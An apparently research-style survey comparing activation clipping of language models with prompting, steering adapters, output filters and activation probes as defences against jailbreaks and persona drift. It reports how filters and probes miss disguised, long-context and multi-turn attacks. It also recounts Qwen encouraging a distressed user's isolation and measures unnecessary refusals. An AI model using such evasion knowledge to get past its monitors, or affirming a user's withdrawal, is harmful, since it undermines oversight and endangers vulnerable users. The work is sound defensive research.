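Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.93 after the real coding session and 0.88 after meaningless filler, so the session hadn't changed its behaviour. With the reminder, it scored 2.77, so the reminder replaced the model's default behaviour rather than restoring it. A well-calibrated floor would leave a model unchanged if its projections were already normal, which is an advantage of setting limits from measurements.

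Reminders can also have unwanted effects on other behaviour. In an earlier comparison of different versions, the statement about the model's identity was enough to fix the answers to personal questions. With that statement alone, however, the model complied only about 30% of the time when asked to give one command without explanation. Adding the formatted example raised this to at least 93%. On four other formatting tasks, the full reminder raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, but the unit conversions did about as well, at 89%.

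Reminders worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a score of 3.00 with the reminder in a recent user message and 2.57 with the same content in the system prompt. The other three Claude models showed smaller differences in the same direction. This is consistent with how attention weights are computed, and it makes a single instruction at the start of a long session a weak prompting baseline for clipping.

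Ding and colleagues did not compare their reminder with activation capping, since their small steering test used only addition.

### Long contexts and unnecessary refusals

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared system prompts with several kinds of steering as defences against jailbreaks. Their method starts with about 18,000 synthetic stories and advice conversations that follow the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. They trained small add-ons on these texts, trained matching ones on similar texts without moral content, and subtracted the second set from the first. The difference is meant to represent the principles without the style of the texts.

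One version of the add-on is a close relative of clipping. At each layer, it replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + α max(0, w · h + c)v,

where training determines w, c and v. Setting α = 1, w = −v and c = a gives

h′ = h + max(0, a − v · h)v,

which is the formula for a floor. A floor is therefore one of the edits that this add-on could learn. Training is free to choose different directions for reading and for changing the activation, so what it actually learned need not resemble clipping.

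On Qwen 3.5 4B, prompts and add-ons worked about equally well against simple jailbreaks in short contexts. The researchers also inserted passages from old books between the system prompt and the harmful request. As the passages grew longer, the prompts lost their effect and eventually did worse than no prompt, while the add-ons remained effective. In attacks spread over several turns, the add-ons with the control subtracted raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points, far more than the prompts did.

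This is the best evidence that acting on every token can beat a prompt in long contexts. But simple refusal steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, also kept working despite the inserted passages, so the advantage doesn't depend on a threshold. Lowet and Kurzeja also placed their instructions only at the beginning, and results from Ding and colleagues suggest that a reminder just before the request would have worked better.

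The add-ons with the control subtracted increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, about as much as refusal steering and somewhat more than prompting. They also lowered scores in programming and tool use, but hardly lowered them in general knowledge or mathematics. A fair comparison of defences would adjust them until they all refused the same number of harmless requests, and then count the successful attacks.

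Activation capping needs the same check, because none of the four benchmarks Lu and colleagues used measures unnecessary refusals. Additive steering along their axis rarely led to outright refusals, so capping may cause fewer unnecessary refusals than these add-ons do. But an answer that misses the point of a harmless question also fails the user, and a test for refusals wouldn't count it.

Zhu and Zhu report that, across the wider literature, prompting remains competitive with common steering methods and sometimes outperforms them when text quality is also considered. Their own experiments suggest that steering only a short span, starting at the last token of the prompt, and leaving the rest of the answer unsteered could narrow the gap. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control gained from steering the whole answer, with less damage to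 general abilities.

They did not test clipping, which already leaves the activations at many tokens unchanged. Clipping only the first few tokens of each answer would be easy to test and might preserve more ability in the cases where a strict cap did harm. It would also remove the protection later in the answer, where clipping should have its clearest advantage over a prompt.

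## Clipping compared with output filtering

An output filter acts on the text a model produces, without changing the model's computation. A classifier, often a second language model, scores how harmful the answer is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the answer or replaces it with a fixed message. Otherwise the user gets the answer unchanged.

Many filters compute several scores. OpenAI's moderation service, which Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, gives a text a separate score for each kind of content, such as harassment, self-harm or violence, and flags the text if any score is over the threshold.

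A streaming filter scores an answer while the model is writing it and stops the output at the first flag. The user may already have read the beginning by then. A filter that waits for the finished answer avoids this problem but delays the whole reply.

Clipping and output filtering both compare a number with a threshold, but only clipping adjusts its response to the distance from the threshold. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks an answer that scores 0.51 just as it blocks one that scores 0.99. When clipping uses a floor, the further a projection falls below the floor, the larger the correction. The model then continues writing, and nothing in the answer shows whether clipping acted.

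### A distressed user under each method

Lu and colleagues replayed a conversation in which Qwen encouraged a user's isolation. When the user proposed going off-grid, Qwen offered to go along, and when the user decided never to talk to anyone else again, Qwen promised never to ask them to change that.

Each of these replies sounds kind, and none contains an insult, a threat or an instruction. A filter that scored them one at a time would probably pass them all, because the harm comes from the model agreeing to each further step of withdrawal.

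With activation capping, Qwen suggested that the user contact other people, but clipping does not alert the operator. The transcript would look reasonable, with no sign that the model would otherwise have drifted. A filter that flagged the conversation could show the user a crisis line or bring in a person, which clipping cannot do.

Nobody seems to have run a filter on this conversation, but tests on similar material suggest that a filter would do badly. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) used dialogues in which a reply is harmful mainly because of its context. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, had an AUROC of 0.59 on them, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

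Kim and colleagues ran three filters on transcripts of 258 counselling conversations and compared the flags with their own labels. They also trained a small Mistral model to recognise harmful counselling.

| Filter | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 34% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 51% | 35% |

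*The last column is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.*

Llama Guard flagged harmless replies almost as often as harmful ones, so its flags barely help to tell them apart in this test. About 90% of the flags were for "specialized advice", which is a normal part of counselling. The test is somewhat unfair to the three general filters, since their developers did not build them to judge counsellors. The sample may also be small, because the published figures are consistent with only 35 harmful replies.

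Signs of distress are harder to act on when they are far apart. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart (2026) gave six models five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either in one message or spread over an ordinary 21-turn conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met the standard set by mental-health support workers in 68–97% of conversations when the signs came together and 59–87% when they were spread out, a comparatively small gap among the models tested. Peart tested models, not filters, but a filter that reads one message at a time has even less information than the models had.

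A filter can instead add up risk over the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests this on several families of attack, including one in which the user gradually builds up an unrestricted character. One version recognised that family almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) without having trained on it. But on two other families left out of training, the AUROC was often below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Such a filter may therefore miss kinds of drift its designers did not anticipate.

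### Performance against jailbreaks

Filters do much better against one well-defined kind of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

That system checked the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers exploited this by disguising answers to look harmless without the question. Disguising an answer also tends to lower its quality. In tests of two other attacks, whose disguises did not depend on the question, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other.

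*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose classifiers read each answer together with the conversation before it. To save computation, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The researchers paid people to attack four versions with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious breach if more than five of eight questions got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

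| Version | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. The final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, while the previous generation may have added about 23.7%.

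The gain in security is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between tests. No one found an attack on the final system that worked for all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme found such attacks on the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

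The new design refused 0.05% of queries, or 1 in 2,000. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but it measured only 0.073% for the previous generation. Most of the apparent improvement therefore doesn't come from the new design.

These figures can't show whether filtering is better than clipping, because the studies used different tasks and measures. Lu and colleagues counted harmful answers to persona jailbreaks in 44 categories, while Cunningham and colleagues counted breaches per thousand queries about weapons. No published experiment seems to test clipping and an output filter on the same model and prompts.

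Steering research usually uses classifiers to grade answers rather than to filter them. *BarrierSteer* (2026), for example, mainly compares its method with other steering methods and uses a harm classifier to grade the answers. A direct comparison of clipping with filtering would need one classifier as the filter and an independent judge to grade the results. If the same classifier did both, the filter would appear perfect because it would block every answer it would otherwise grade as harmful.

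### Activation probes

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. The simplest kind is a linear probe, whose score depends only on the projection along one direction, which can be the same projection that clipping uses. But a probe produces a decision, as an output filter does, and leaves the activation unchanged.

Because one flag ends the answer, a probe must not flag an answer over a single odd token. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, about 2% of harmless 2,000-token answers would be cut off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and they use a running average when the probe is in use. Clipping can act on single tokens because one unnecessary correction usually has little effect.

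Their probe reads all layers of the model, and about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks got past it. They estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion weights. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the paper compares several probe designs with language models prompted to act as filters. The findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

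| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly changes the average. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which almost solves this problem.

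However, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, about three times its miss rate for short attacks. Access to activations therefore doesn't guarantee detecting gradual escalation. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes only on users' prompts, so the result doesn't show how well probes would detect drift in a model's answers.

Another monitor, from *Safe responses matter* (2026), runs a classifier on each of several layers and releases an answer only if more than half of the classifiers label it safe. Park and colleagues' monitor, GAUGE, tracks the probabilities the model assigns to emotional words. It raised the AUROC on their dialogues from 0.59 to 0.67, which is still weak, and added only 2–3% to the running time. They warn that it may flag sympathetic replies as harmful because those also use sad words.

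Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection on the Assistant Axis as a live monitor, which could supply the record that clipping lacks. The software would log each projection at the first clipped layer, just before clipping it. No earlier layer is clipped, so clipping could affect this reading only through the text the model has already written.

### The cost of a mistake

A filter's false alarm blocks a whole answer that may have been good. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when they set their thresholds, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks because attacks are rare.

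Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 91% of attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts. The probe then raises about 77 false alarms for every attack it catches, so it makes sense to send a flagged prompt to a better classifier before refusing it. Kramár and colleagues found that leaving about 8% of prompts to a language model gave a lower error rate than either the probe or that model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

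Needless clipping changes an answer slightly instead of blocking it, as a filter would, but it can happen far more often. With the floor that Lu and colleagues chose, clipping probably edits activations at some tokens in nearly every answer. If a blocked answer is worth nothing, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 answer in 2,000 lowers the average value of answers by 0.05%. Clipping that affects every answer is worse for users if it lowers that average by more than 0.05%. Benchmarks with a margin of two or three percentage points can't detect a loss that small.

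Users who get a refusal from an output filter also know that something happened and can rephrase the question or complain, but they have no reason to suspect clipping when it makes a story slightly blander.

An output filter that misses a harmful answer passes it in full. When clipping fails to prevent a harmful answer, it may still weaken the answer, or it may have no effect.

### Access, delay and records

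| | Text filter | Activation probe | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The text | The model's activations | Permission to change activations |
| Who can run it | Anyone who handles the text | The provider, or anyone with the weights | The provider, or anyone with the weights |
| Delay | A wait for part or all of the answer | Almost none | Almost none |
| Record | Text, score and decision | Score and decision | None, unless the software logs its corrections |
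| Moving to a new model | Often possible without changes | Needs new training | Needs a new direction and band |

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can filter the answers itself. It can keep its filter when the provider updates the model, although it should test the filter again. A steering direction is specific to one model, so clipping would require new measurements after each update.

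Output filters are easier to audit than clipping because a reviewer can read the blocked answer and decide whether blocking it was right. However, the blocked answer doesn't fully explain the filter's decision. The services that Kim and colleagues tested do not report which words caused a flag, and a few results changed when the researchers ran the same transcript again.

A log of clipping corrections would contain exact numbers but would not show how the corrections changed the answer. To find out, a reviewer would have to regenerate the answer without clipping, preferably several times, because answers also vary by chance.

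### Using both

An operator with access to the activations can use clipping and a filter together. In an invented example, a filter misses 10% of harmful answers, and clipping fails to prevent 40% of them. If the failures are independent, both methods fail in

0.10 × 0.40 = 4%

of cases. But if clipping also fails in every case that the filter misses, both fail in 10% of cases, and clipping adds nothing to the filter's protection. In general, the combined failure rate is 0.10 × q, where q is the share of the filter's misses that clipping also fails to prevent. Clipping's overall failure rate of 40% doesn't determine q, so someone has to measure it.

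Some evidence suggests that q may be low. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less strongly with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Activation and text signals therefore seem to fail in partly different cases. However, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to detect harmful content, whereas the Assistant Axis measures only how close the model is to its usual character.

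The two methods can also miss different failures. A slow drift into exclusive companionship may lower the projection without producing a sentence that a filter would flag. A disguised request for dangerous information may leave the projection normal, but a filter that reads the whole exchange might still catch the answer.

The calculation assumes that clipping doesn't change the filter's accuracy, which may be wrong because the filter checks text that the clipped model wrote. Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, the filter alone would miss 100. Clipping would leave 400 harmful answers, and the filter would miss 40 of these if its miss rate stayed at 10%. But if clipping mostly removed the blatant answers, or made the remaining ones sound more professional, the miss rate could rise. At 30%, the filter would miss 120 answers, more than without clipping. An operator who adds clipping to a filtered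 model should therefore test the filter again on the clipped model's answers.
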